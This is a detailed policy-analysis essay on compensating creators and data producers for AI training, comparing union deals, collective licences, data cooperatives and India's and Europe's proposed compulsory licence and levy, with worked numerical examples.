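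The writers made concessions too. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5 percent in the first year. From 2027 writers will pay premiums for their own health coverage, which used to be free, and the most they can owe for in-network care under the main plan will rise from $1,000 to $2,500 a year. The earnings needed to qualify for coverage will go up from $46,759 to $53,773.

It isn't clear whether the guild gave up AI payments to get the health money, but a rough calculation suggests why it might have. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year. If a studio licensed its scripts for that much and gave writers a quarter of the money, they would receive $12.5 million a year. The companies' new health contributions average $70 million a year, so it would take almost six such licences to match them. The health money is also more certain, because companies owe it whenever they pay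 writers.

Even a small AI payment could have set a valuable precedent. August said the aim was to "stake a claim", and residuals can grow along with a new market. Unless a studio volunteers to pay, the writers will probably have to wait until 2030 to try again.

### The journalists' share at *Le Monde*

Journalists at *Le Monde* did get a quarter of its AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union leverage. French law probably helped too. Since 2019 it has entitled press publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their articles, and journalists to a fair share of that money. The journalists could therefore focus on the size of their share, whereas the screenwriters first had to establish that they were owed anything.

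Without such a rule, the company that owns the rights may keep all the money. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same concern about licensing under European copyright law.

### The licence that Yahoo joined

In November 2026 a nonprofit called the Internet Licensing Collective launched a collective licence, a single licence that covers many rightholders' works, with a shared body distributing the proceeds. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the collective counts more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms as participants. In WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), a representative says the licence appeals to developers because they can sign one deal instead of 100,000.

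Yahoo was the first customer, for an AI answer tool called Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on revenue, but the amount is secret.

The collective divides the money according to how AI answers use each publisher's material, and doesn't try to measure what an article contributed to training. When a user asks a question, a tool like Scout can look up articles and give them to a model, which bases its answer on them. The software can record which articles it used. The rule, which Deck (2026) quotes at Nieman Lab, takes into account how much of the material an answer uses and whether it credits the publisher. Using an article to check a fact might earn the publisher less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press.

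Suppose, using invented figures, that Yahoo paid $100,000 for one month, the collective kept 10 percent, and a credited display counted for three points and a fact check for one.

| Publisher | Use in answers | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 1,000 credited displays | 3,000 | $45,000 |
| News agency | 3,000 fact checks | 3,000 | $45,000 |
| Old encyclopedia | None, but the model trained on it | 0 | $0 |

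The licence would not meet the screenwriters' demand for payment for training. It can pay immediately for a report on last night's council meeting that no model has trained on, but it pays nothing for the encyclopedia, from which the model may have learned a great deal. The licence is still much easier to administer than a fund based on Shapley values.

It could also help with the problem at Stack Overflow, because a site would earn money from new answers that chatbots look up. RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)*, submitted to the UK Parliament under the organization's earlier name, lists Stack Overflow and Reddit among the participating publishers. But whether the people who wrote the posts received any of that money would probably depend on the sites.

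The blanket fee may improve the choice of sources. Once Yahoo has paid it, using another article from the collective costs nothing extra, so Yahoo has no financial reason to choose a cheap source over a good one. But publishers will have a reason to write whatever the software is likely to select, much as they already write headlines for search engines.

The organization's running costs also matter. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) reports that collecting societies charge fees of 5 to 30 percent and that some AI startups advertise taking a cut of 25 to 50 percent. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that such terms will be hard to change once they become normal.

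Yahoo was a willing buyer and one of the first supporters of the collective's technical standard (RSL Collective, *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing*, 2025). A developer that would rather not pay would be a better test. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* points out that the standard works mostly as a request, so publishers need network companies to block crawlers that ignore it. Guaglione also reports an estimate by Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. This projection from an economic model seems optimistic as long as developers can get much of the material without paying.

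### Bargaining through trusted intermediaries

Vincent, Prewitt and Li make a broader case for bargaining over data in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. Producers can earn a return only if something limits copying, such as copyright or secrecy. AI makes copyright less useful for this because a model can extract a text's ideas and facts without reproducing its protected wording. Vincent, Prewitt and Li fear that most of the gains will then go to whoever has the most capital, and that other people will stop producing information for the public.

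They want trusted intermediaries to hold information on behalf of large groups and decide who may use it. An intermediary might be a union, a professional body or a member-owned data cooperative. It could negotiate payment, limits on what a developer does with the data, and a duty to report how the data was used. It could also withhold some data from developers so that independent researchers could test models on material not used in training.

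These other terms could improve a model's behavior more than paying for existing work. For example, if patients' representatives supplied medical conversations on condition that the developer didn't use them to train a model that sells insurance, that condition would change what the developer could build.

Bargaining over training data requires control over access to it, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li urge data producers to block the ways developers can get the same material without negotiating. The screenwriters had a strong union but did not control access to their scripts, because the studios held them.

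### Antitrust law and the danger of a cartel

US antitrust law generally prohibits independent businesses from agreeing on prices, but it makes an exception for employees who bargain through a union. Screenwriters can bargain together because they are employees, which is also the main reason the studios own their scripts. Novelists usually keep their copyrights, but they could be breaking the law if they agreed on a minimum price for AI training.

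Collective licences can be legal. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled in CBS's case against the music licensing organization BMI that a blanket licence is not automatically illegal price fixing. The Court took into account that broadcasters could still deal with composers directly. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, leaves even more to its members. It negotiated a standard contract with the AI company Bria, but Digiday reports that each member signs individually.

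Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators for a safe harbor, a rule confirming that certain kinds of joint bargaining don't violate antitrust law. They see this as perhaps the most fundamental requirement, because producers who fear prosecution may never organize. They acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that harms the market.

Joint selling can raise prices when datasets are near-duplicates, like those of photographers A and B, but it can lower prices when datasets are useful only in combination. Suppose three archives are worth $90,000 to a developer together and nothing separately. If each owner asks for $40,000, the total is $120,000 and the developer won't buy. A single seller of all three would have to ask for less than $90,000 to make a sale.

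A cartel could also shut out small developers. Suppose one large company would pay $10 million for a licence and five startups would pay $1 million each. A collective that charged everyone the same price would earn the most by charging $10 million, so the startups would go without data that costs nothing to copy. A fee of 10 percent of revenue could avoid this. If the large company had revenue of $100 million and each startup had $10 million, all six could buy a licence and the collective would earn $15 million. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, gives a similar reason for its revenue-based fee.

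### Holdouts and substitutes

A safe harbor wouldn't make everyone join a collective. As with the street photographers earlier, a publisher that stays out can charge more once its competitors have withdrawn their material. Large publishers need a collective least, and several already have their own deals. The freedom to make separate deals makes a collective licence easier to defend in court, but it also weakens the collective's threat to withhold material.

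Developers can also look for substitutes. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a developer can partly replace data by spending more on computing to generate synthetic text, though this works less well for unusual cases and new subjects. Public datasets also hold prices down. A developer could replace Hollywood scripts with novels, subtitles or scripts from countries where the guild has no members.

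News is harder to replace, because a model can't generate the result of yesterday's election. Publishers of new facts are probably in a stronger position than screenwriters, provided they can stop developers from taking the same facts from other websites. They also have reason to insist on money instead of links, since the Reuters Institute found that only a third of users say they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers.

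### Whether a stake in the gains improves the data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li also claim that bargaining would lead to better AI. They write that "people provide higher quality data when they are aligned with the project", because they have a stake in the gains. They expect people without a stake to stop contributing in good faith, keep important information secret and resist surveillance. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it and measure nothing themselves.

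Some evidence suggests that people withhold work when they object to its use. For example, photographers whose pictures were in Unsplash's dataset uploaded less. But this doesn't show whether the quality of their work changes. The closest evidence on the effect of having a stake probably comes from profit sharing at ordinary companies. In 1990 Martin Weitzman and Douglas Kruse reviewed the research and found that profit sharing usually went along with somewhat higher productivity. However, more productive workers don't necessarily supply more honest or accurate data.

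Equal shares gave creator L only a weak reason to improve her pictures, and the incentive shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a journalist's better reporting brings *Le Monde* another €1,000 in AI revenue. The journalists' quarter is €250, and if 500 of them split it equally, the one who did the work gets 50 cents. Journalists would have to be motivated mainly by pride, trust or pressure from colleagues.

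None of the three arrangements has tested the claim. The screenwriters received no share, *Le Monde*'s journalists already had professional reasons to be accurate, and Yahoo's licence is too new. A proper test would randomly offer some contributors a share of revenue, others a flat fee and others nothing. Experts would then judge the data without knowing which offer each person had received.

Even a positive result would leave the problem of flattery, because contributors with a stake in a chatbot's revenue benefit from whatever sells.

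### People outside the bargain

The guild represents screenwriters, so winning a residual for AI training would not have helped the novelists and amateur writers whose stories also train models. It might even have hurt them, because the guild would then have had a financial reason to welcome more licensing.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose a broad coalition that includes unions, online communities and whole professions. It would represent more of the people affected, but its members would disagree about more. A single licence can't satisfy both an illustrator who wants to keep AI out of the trade and one who wants to be paid for training data. A coalition of data producers also wouldn't represent the people who use the resulting models, who may care more about candid answers than about how developers and data producers divide the money.

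## Data cooperatives

A data cooperative is owned by the people whose data it pools, and it decides on their behalf who may use the data and on what terms. The Hollywood writers had a strong union, but the studios held the scripts. A cooperative tries to avoid that weakness by holding the data itself. In 2019 Hardjono and Pentland compared data cooperatives to credit unions, which look after their members' savings and belong to them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that their version would also analyze the data for the members and return the resulting value to them.

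### From joining to payout

A data cooperative might consist of patients with the same rare disease. A patient joins by buying a small share and agreeing to certain uses of her data. The cooperative copies her records from the hospital and her phone, checks them and stores them with everyone else's in a common format. The members elect a board, usually with one vote each. When a drug company wants the data, the board negotiates a price and limits on use, then asks the members to approve the deal, either by a vote or individually.

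The cooperative can enforce those limits most easily if the company's software runs on the cooperative's computers and only the results leave. If the company takes a copy, the cooperative has to rely on the contract and be able to afford a lawsuit. Withdrawal is harder once a model has been trained, because a patient can delete her records but not what the model learned from them. After paying its costs, the cooperative can divide the income among members or spend it on better services.

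Like a data cooperative, a union bargains for its members, but it usually doesn't hold their data. In a data trust, trustees control the data and have a legal duty to act for the people it came from, who generally can't vote the trustees out. A commercial broker answers to its owners and pays people only as much as it must. Janssen, Cloete and Singh use the term data intermediary for trusts and similar bodies that stand between people and those who want their data.

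### MIDATA and its unpaid members

MIDATA is a nonprofit cooperative in Zurich that stores health records and other personal data. Under MIDATA's *Statuten* (2019), people who live in Switzerland can apply to join by buying one share for 40 Swiss francs, and each member has one vote. People can also open a data account without joining. Nobody else may use an account holder's data, even in anonymized form, without explicit consent. Account holders can export or delete their data.

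MIDATA's members elect a board and a data ethics council of three to seven people. The board sets the terms for outside use of the data, and the council reviews services and research projects. The council can only make recommendations to the board, but it can call a general meeting, which can replace the board. If MIDATA closes, it must delete all the data and give its remaining assets to a similar nonprofit, so neither its creditors nor a new owner could sell the records.

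*Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* gives researchers and pharmaceutical companies as examples of data users. Any payment they make goes to MIDATA. Members earn nothing, because the statutes ban dividends and any service that would let people sell access to their own data. Members who leave don't get back the 40 francs they paid for membership.

MIDATA's statutes justify the ban as a way to avoid ethically problematic incentives, and its *My Data* compares sharing data to giving blood. The comparison gives little support to the ban, since nearly all the rewards tested at real blood drives increased donations.

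MIDATA has at least survived. Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft* lists it as active in June 2026, and SERO, an app that MIDATA promotes, won medical awards for 2024 and 2025. MIDATA also quotes a study of health data intermediaries by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, which concluded that MIDATA's model gives people the most power. But MIDATA's account of itself gives no membership or revenue figures, so its size is hard to judge. The president of its board and its head of application development both work at Bern University of Applied Sciences, so it probably avoids some of the costs a start-up would face.

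### Driver's Seat and its customers in government

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hail and delivery drivers, planned to share its profits. It began in 2019, according to the DRK Foundation, one of its funders. Drivers installed a free app that explained how the cooperative would use their data. With their permission, the app collected their hours, miles and pay from companies such as Uber and Lyft. The benefits to drivers included learning their hourly wage after expenses (Platform Cooperativism Resource Library, 2020).

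The cooperative sold combined data to local and state governments for planning and policy. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that users could become members, which made them eligible for a share of the profits and a seat on the board.

Driver's Seat probably had few profits to share. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory described the cooperative's work in the past tense and listed its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The cooperative seems to have offered drivers a useful service without finding a lasting way to fund it.

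### The Reddit users' pool

In April 2024 Vana, the network that Kazlauskas co-founded, launched r/datadao, a pool of Reddit users' data for sale to AI developers. The pool is a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which uses blockchain software to record its rules and votes. Users received tokens for uploading their data, and received more if they had more karma, the points Reddit users earn when others vote for their posts. Kazlauskas described such pools as "a bit like a labor union for data", according to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*. The Cryptonomist's *Reddit data DAO and everything to know about Gen AI model training* (2024) reports, from an interview with Kazlauskas, that 140,000 people with verified Reddit accounts signed up in the first week.

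Voting rights come with the tokens, which people can trade. An investor who never posted on Reddit can therefore buy influence over the data, and a contributor who sells her tokens loses her vote. This makes the pool more like a shareholder-owned company than a cooperative.

In April 2025 the token holders agreed to license part of the data to Flower AI for training an open-source model called Collective-1. The proposal, r/datadao's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*, required proof of contributors' consent, limits on the purpose and duration of use, and a right to revoke access, but it did not specify a price. The proceeds would pay for operations and marketing, and the holders would vote later on whether to reward contributors. The licence won 99.4 percent of the votes, but only about 15 percent of the total token supply was used to vote.

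The holders also approved a system meant to limit the power of large investors, in which casting *v* votes requires *v*² voting tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens gets 10, but splitting the 10,000 tokens across 100 accounts yields 1,000 votes. r/datadao's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration* relies on voting tokens being non-transferable to prevent this, although an investor could still divide ordinary tokens among accounts before exchanging them for voting tokens.

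Zerion's *RData (RDAT)* values all 30 million tokens at about $13,000. That is 9 cents for each of the first 140,000 people, though the valuation may refer to an old version of the token. In October 2026 Vana still listed the pool but was mainly promoting a way for individuals to move their own data between apps.

### Why data cooperatives stay small

Project Liberty Institute's *From Theory to Action* reports that people who run or study data cooperatives agree that they are rare and often small. One reason is the difficulty of raising money. A cooperative has to build software and recruit members before it has much to sell, and if every member has one vote, it can't offer investors control in return for capital. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that the ride-hailing cooperative TDC had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt, while its rivals had used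 venture capital to pay for years of price cuts. Vana, which accepts venture capital, had raised $20 million by 2024.

Each member's data also earns very little. In June 2025 about 10,000 Spotify users sold information about their favorite artists through Vana for $55,000, or roughly $5 each in tokens. Kazlauskas wished it had been "a hundred times" more, according to Slashdot's *Spotify Peeved After 10,000 Users Sold Data To Build AI Tools*. If a cooperative cost $1 million a year to run and made one such sale a year at $5.50 a member, it would need more than 180,000 members to break even, before paying them anything. Spotify also warned the group's developers that they were violating its terms.

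The Reddit pool's worst problem was probably that other copies of the posts existed. Reddit keeps its users' posts and licenses them to Google, so the pool only added a second seller. Other developers may have taken the posts without paying either seller. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping millions of users' comments to train Claude, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic disputed the claims. If Reddit wins, any damages will go to the company, not to the people who wrote the comments. The pool also depended on Reddit for its own copies, and Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its data export system, according to Best of AI.

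### When members' data exposes other people

*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law et al., 2025) calls for collective decisions about data use because one person's data can expose others. A cooperative can take this effect into account if the people affected are members and its decisions bind all members. For example, an agent acting for both Ana and Beth would have refused to sell.

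MIDATA's statutes give account holders the exclusive right to decide whether to share their data, so a woman can share her DNA test with a project even if her brother is a member and objects. The ethics council could advise against the project, and the ban on payment at least means that nobody exposes a relative for money. Letting the group overrule her would protect her brother better, but it would take away the personal control that may have persuaded her to join.

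Even a binding vote can lead to a bad decision because each member's vote has equal weight, however much they stand to lose. Suppose a sale would bring 90 members $5 each and cost the other 10 the equivalent of $100 each in lost privacy. The sale would pass 90 to 10, although the members would lose $550 overall. The cooperative could prevent this by giving the 10 a veto or requiring the others to compensate them.

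People outside the cooperative have no vote. Gizmodo reports that the data people can sell through Vana includes private messages from Reddit, Twitter and Telegram. The sender or recipient of a message may not have joined the pool. A cooperative could remove that person's words or ask for their consent, but both cost money and make the data less useful to a buyer. Unless a law or its own statutes require it, the cooperative has little reason to do either.

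### An intermediary for creative work

In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) consider how an intermediary could improve the quality of people's future work. They look for a middle ground between letting developers use everything for free and giving each creator a strict right to refuse.

In their model, a single AI developer buys content from *N* creators. Each creator's work is an estimate of the best answer to a user's question, with some error. Work of quality *k* costs the creator $ck^2/2$ to produce, and higher-quality work tends to have smaller errors. The creators' errors have correlation $\rho$, so when $\rho$ is high, they tend to make the same mistakes. The developer combines their work and sets a price per unit of quality. Creators can't sell to the public directly and don't create for pleasure, so under free use they produce nothing.

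If each creator has strict property rights, the quality they supply is

$$k^* = \frac{1}{2c\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]}$$

which is exactly half the level that would be best for society. With 10 creators and *c* = 1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between creators' errors | Quality each supplies | Best quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

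Quality falls to half the best level entirely because a single buyer, the developer, sets the price. Farboodi and colleagues also blame the similarity of creators' work, but the shortfall is still half when that work is uncorrelated. Similarity lowers the price, but it lowers the best level of quality just as much, because there is less to gain from effort that others duplicate. If the developer had to pay what the last unit of quality was worth to it, creators would supply the best amount. The result is therefore a stronger argument against monopsony than against property rights.

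In an extended version of the model, some creators share a bias or follow the same fashion, while others are more original. The original creators' quality again falls to half the best level, but strong conformists' quality falls by at most about a fifth. Farboodi and colleagues call this an originality penalty, although the developer pays the original creators more per unit of quality. They expect original creators to leave the market and AI models to deteriorate as a result, but they haven't proved this.

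Their proposed intermediary would license many creators' work together, set a minimum price and pay a bonus for originality:

$$\text{Payment}_i = (1-\tau)R_i + \gamma\,\sigma_i\,C(k_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is what creator *i*'s work earns from use, $\tau$ is a tax on those earnings, $\sigma_i$ is an originality score, $C(k_i)$ is the cost of producing the work and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a popular creator earns $900 from use and has an originality score of 0.1, while an original creator earns $100 and has a score of 0.9. Each work costs $200 to produce. With a tax of 10 percent and $\gamma$ = 0.5, the popular creator would receive $820 and the original one $180.

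The popular creator would be $80 better off outside the scheme, so membership might have to be compulsory. If membership were compulsory and most members were popular creators, they could vote to abolish the bonus. Farboodi and colleagues recognize both dangers and consider giving more votes to creators whose work is unusual. They also point out that a private intermediary might neglect its members' interests and would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

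Setting the minimum price would also be difficult. In the model, a price high enough to produce the best quality would use up all the developer's revenue, so a developer with computing bills to pay would refuse to buy. The intermediary could use what readers pay for similar work as a guide, but it would lose that guide if AI developers became the main customers.

The bonus could also distort what people create. It rises with a creator's costs, so creators have a reason to exaggerate them, and a score for originality could reward a writer who invents facts.

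### Whether a cooperative's data is better

Developers who scrape the internet can do a good deal of quality control without knowing who wrote a text. For example, they can remove texts with negative Shapley values, which sped up training in the GPT-2 experiment. Nicole and colleagues argue that quality control is nearly impossible with scraped data, but they offer no measurements.

Unlike a scraper, a cooperative can ask the person who supplied the data about it. She can correct a wrong diagnosis, or explain that her step count fell because her phone broke and not because she was ill. The cooperative can also record where each item came from and what she agreed to. Because she can authorize the link, it can connect records that different organizations hold, such as her hospital file and fitness data.

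Driver's Seat offers the best evidence that a data cooperative can produce new information. It combined pay from several apps with drivers' hours and expenses, so it could show drivers which company paid best and when. Co-founder Hays Witt told the Mozilla Foundation that drivers were often stunned by the results and changed which apps they worked for. This is a founder's account, and nobody trained an AI model on the data to see whether the model performed better.

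People who join a health cooperative may be younger or more comfortable with technology than most patients, so a model trained on their records could work badly for everyone else. Rewards can also attract poor data. The Reddit pool checked that people owned their accounts and paid more to those with more karma, but false posts can earn karma for being funny.

A cooperative's ability to ask its members again later may matter most for teaching a model to behave well. For example, a patients' cooperative could supply a conversation in which a chatbot told a patient not to worry, along with her opinion of that advice a month later, when she knew whether it was right. Her later opinion would be closer to what she could endorse on reflection than a thumbs-up given on the spot. A developer could ask its own users the same question, but members might answer a cooperative more frankly about medical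 matters if they trusted it more than the developer.

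## India's proposed compulsory licence and Europe's proposed levy

A data cooperative can bargain only for the people who join it. A government could instead let developers train on nearly everyone's work and make them pay into a common fund. An Indian government committee recommended this in December 2025, and the think tank Open Future proposed a version for the European Union in November 2026.

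### How India's licence would work

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee in April 2025. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted to train AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment, while the publishers, broadcasters and music companies all wanted to negotiate their own licences. The committee's working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), rejects both positions. It argues that free training would leave people with little reason to create new work once AI competes with them. It also argues that negotiating with what could be a billion copyright owners would be impractical, and that refusals would leave gaps in the data that might bias models.

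The committee instead proposes a compulsory licence. A developer could train on any copyrighted work to which it had lawful access, and the owner could not refuse. The developer would still have to pay to get past a newspaper's paywall, for example. It would owe no royalties until it earned money from the model, and would then pay them every year. The same rule would apply to models already on the market.

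A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. Its members would be organizations of rightholders, one for each class of work, such as music or literature. Each developer would fill in a form describing its training data, which CRCAT would use to divide the royalties among the classes. The member organizations would then pay everyone who had registered a work, including people who hadn't joined. Unregistered works and works that appeared after the model's training would earn nothing. If a class had no organization, CRCAT would hold its money for three years and then spend it on things like studios and training for people in that field.

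### Revenue or profit

Under the working paper's section on rates, developers would pay a percentage of "gross global revenue (excluding taxes)" from commercializing the AI system. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (Aggarwal, 2026) instead refers to "profit revenues". The confusion may come from a later passage in the working paper that mentions paying creators once a system "generates profits", but the rest of the scheme refers to revenue.

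According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. A royalty on operating profit would have raised nothing, while a 1 percent royalty on revenue would have raised $170 million. Revenue is also harder to hide than profit, because a company can reduce its reported profit by paying high fees to its own subsidiaries.

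The paper leaves the rate to a proposed committee of officials and experts, including one member from CRCAT and one representing AI developers. This committee would review the rate every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. As a precedent, the paper cites a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2 percent of their advertising revenue. India's technology ministry supported the plan but wanted to exempt developers with little revenue. Most of the drafting committee thought this unnecessary, since those developers would owe little anyway.

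### Dissent, objections and delay

The committee members from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented. They wanted developers to be free to train on lawfully accessed works, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner opted out. Owners could opt out with a machine-readable notice on public web pages and through contract terms elsewhere. The majority replied that many small creators wouldn't know how to opt out and couldn't tell whether developers had respected their choice. A notice also stops working once somebody copies the text to another site without it.

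Rightholders have objected to losing the right to refuse a licence. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that compulsory licences "severely devalue copyrighted works" and that one scheme can't suit every industry. Aggarwal notes that a similar draft decree in Spain failed after a backlash, even though it let rightholders opt out. In an informal survey there, authors said they would rather not have their work licensed to AI developers. Aggarwal also sees a conflict between compulsory and open licences, because some authors have deliberately let anyone use their work commercially for free.

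The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* criticizes basing the charge on a developer's global revenue, which it says has no rational connection with the harm to creators. The center, part of an Indian law school, also notes that Indian copyright law covers only acts in India. A developer could therefore train its model abroad, sell it to Indian users and owe nothing. If India closed this loophole and other countries copied its plan, the charges would add up, so that ten countries each charging 1 percent of global revenue would take 10 percent in total.

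India's government had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on October 4 that the committee still had not prepared it. The Delhi High Court has since decided a case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI, the first in India to consider whether training infringes copyright. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. Developers would gain less from a paid licence the more training courts allow under existing law.

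### The levy proposed for Europe

EU law already lets companies train without payment on works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. Earlier in 2026, the French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) turns the idea into a more detailed mechanism. Open Future consulted Mistral and another European developer, Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

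The levy would apply to any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund. In return, owners of publicly available content could no longer opt out of training. They could still put their work behind a paywall or other access control and sell licences to it. Researchers and open-source developers would owe nothing unless somebody sold access to their models. The levy wouldn't cover articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, so publishers could continue to license those separately, as the Internet Licensing Collective does.

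Most of the money would go to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A smaller but significant share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. India's plan reserves nothing for such institutions, and Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the plan's focus on rightholders its "fundamental shortcoming". Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) goes further than Open Future by proposing a levy for a general fund supporting open information, with no individual right to payment.

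Open Future wrote its paper for a European Commission consultation on copyright. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the consultation opened on September 29 with a deadline of November 3, a week before Open Future published. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI developers to use their work. It has not adopted Open Future's mechanism, which still lacks a rate and a legal text. But pressure for some kind of payment is growing. According to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), thirteen European countries, led by Germany, have called on the EU to change its copyright rules so that AI companies must pay creators.

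Open Future would base its levy on sales in the EU, which avoids two of the problems with India's base. A company couldn't escape the levy by training elsewhere, and if every country charged 1 percent of sales within its own borders, a developer would never owe more than 1 percent of its total sales. The levy is harder to apply to companies that build their own model into a search engine or office program and never sell access to it separately. Open Future would apparently treat this as a sale too, but hasn't settled how to measure it.

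### The case for keeping the opt-out

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defends the EU's present rules. Meta, which would probably have to pay a levy, funded the research. Biga estimates that completely free training could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. Opt-outs would reduce this gain by €258 billion, and an opt-in system, in which developers need permission for each work, would eliminate the remaining €942 billion.

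These figures are not evidence against a levy because, unlike the opt-in system in Biga's comparison, India's plan and Open Future's would not require developers to ask permission. If opt-outs really cost €258 billion, replacing them with a levy might recover some of that money, though the levy would have its own costs.

Some of Biga's other arguments do apply. Compulsory fees could hold back an industry that isn't yet profitable, which seems a real concern for small European developers. Years of negotiation over new rules could also deter investment whatever the outcome. The warning that companies will move abroad is less convincing against a levy on European sales, which a company could avoid only by giving up its European customers.

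Some economists and creators criticise the opt-out. Free training with opt-outs is the worst option, according to a study quoted by PYMNTS, because it reduces the data available now and provides no money for future work. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that the EU mechanism is widely thought to fall short in practice.

But unlike a payment made afterwards, an opt-out can change what a model learns. Suppose people with eating disorders run a public support forum and don't want a chatbot to learn from their posts. Under current EU rules, the forum can opt out and stay open to readers. Under India's plan or Open Future's, the forum would have to restrict access to keep its posts out of training, and people looking for help might not find it. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects India's plan to push more material behind paywalls for the same reason.

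### Who would get the money

The table shows how the $170 million that a 1 percent charge would have raised from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue could be divided if owners had registered 10 million works. It ignores administrative costs and the division between classes. India's working paper lets each member organization choose how to pay its registrants. An organization could pay an equal amount per work, or it could use the paper's illustrative split, which gives 60 percent of the money to high-value works, 30 percent to medium-value works and 10 percent to low-value works. For that split, the table assumes 1 million high-value works, 3 million medium-value works and 6 million low-value works. For Open Future's plan, it assumes that 30 percent goes to public institutions and the rest is paid equally per work.

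| Distribution rule | One high-value novel | 1,000 low-value blog posts | Reserved for open information |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, equal amount per work | $17 | $17,000 | $0 |
| India, by value | $102 | $2,833 | $0 |
| Open Future | $12 | $11,900 | $51 million |
| Creative Commons | $0 | $0 | $170 million |

Every row uses the same $170 million to make the rules comparable. Open Future's levy would raise much less than that from Anthropic, because it covers only EU sales. If EU sales were a fifth of the total, the levy would raise $34 million.

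Paying equally per work would give a blogger with 1,000 short posts 1,000 times as much as a novelist with one book. Each payment would also shrink as more people registered. If a billion owners each registered one work, they would get 17 cents each. Paying them $10 each would take 59 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The Cyril Shroff Centre therefore seems right that equal payments would be too small to encourage much new work.

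### Why a flat charge does little for data quality

A charge set at a flat share of revenue doesn't depend on which data the developer used. Two companies that each earn $1 billion owe the same amount, even if one trained on carefully checked medical advice and the other on leaked emails. The charge therefore redistributes money without correcting for the benefits or harms of the data.

In the earlier example of the nurse and the genetic record, a 1 percent charge on revenue would reduce what the record is worth to the developer from $300 to $297. The developer would still buy it for $100, despite the $400 of harm to the man's relatives. The charge would have to exceed two thirds of revenue to stop the purchase.

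The charge also slightly reduces the reward for good data. At 1 percent, the most that the developer would pay the nurse for another file of corrected answers falls from $300 to $297, because the developer owes the charge on the extra revenue but can't deduct her fee. At 20 percent, the most it would pay her is $240. A charge on profit would avoid this effect, because the developer could deduct her fee.

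### Changing who gets paid

Shapley values could be used to pay more for better data, but the Indian committee rejected them, partly because it doubted that they could capture the complex interactions inside a neural network. The value score in its working paper mostly measures popularity. Website traffic counts for 40 percent, licensing for 30, citations for 15, awards for 10 and social media attention for 5. A popular article full of false medical claims could outscore an accurate one that few people read.

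The score would also be easy to manipulate. In the example, moving a work from the low-value group to the high-value group is worth about $99 a quarter, so spending $20 on fake visitors to do so would be profitable. Equal payments avoid this problem but reward volume. Somebody could use a chatbot to write 10,000 articles, then post them online and register them before the next model is trained. At $17 each, the articles would earn about $170,000 a quarter. The working paper proposes fingerprinting and other checks for fake and duplicate works, but these may not catch text that is original but worthless.

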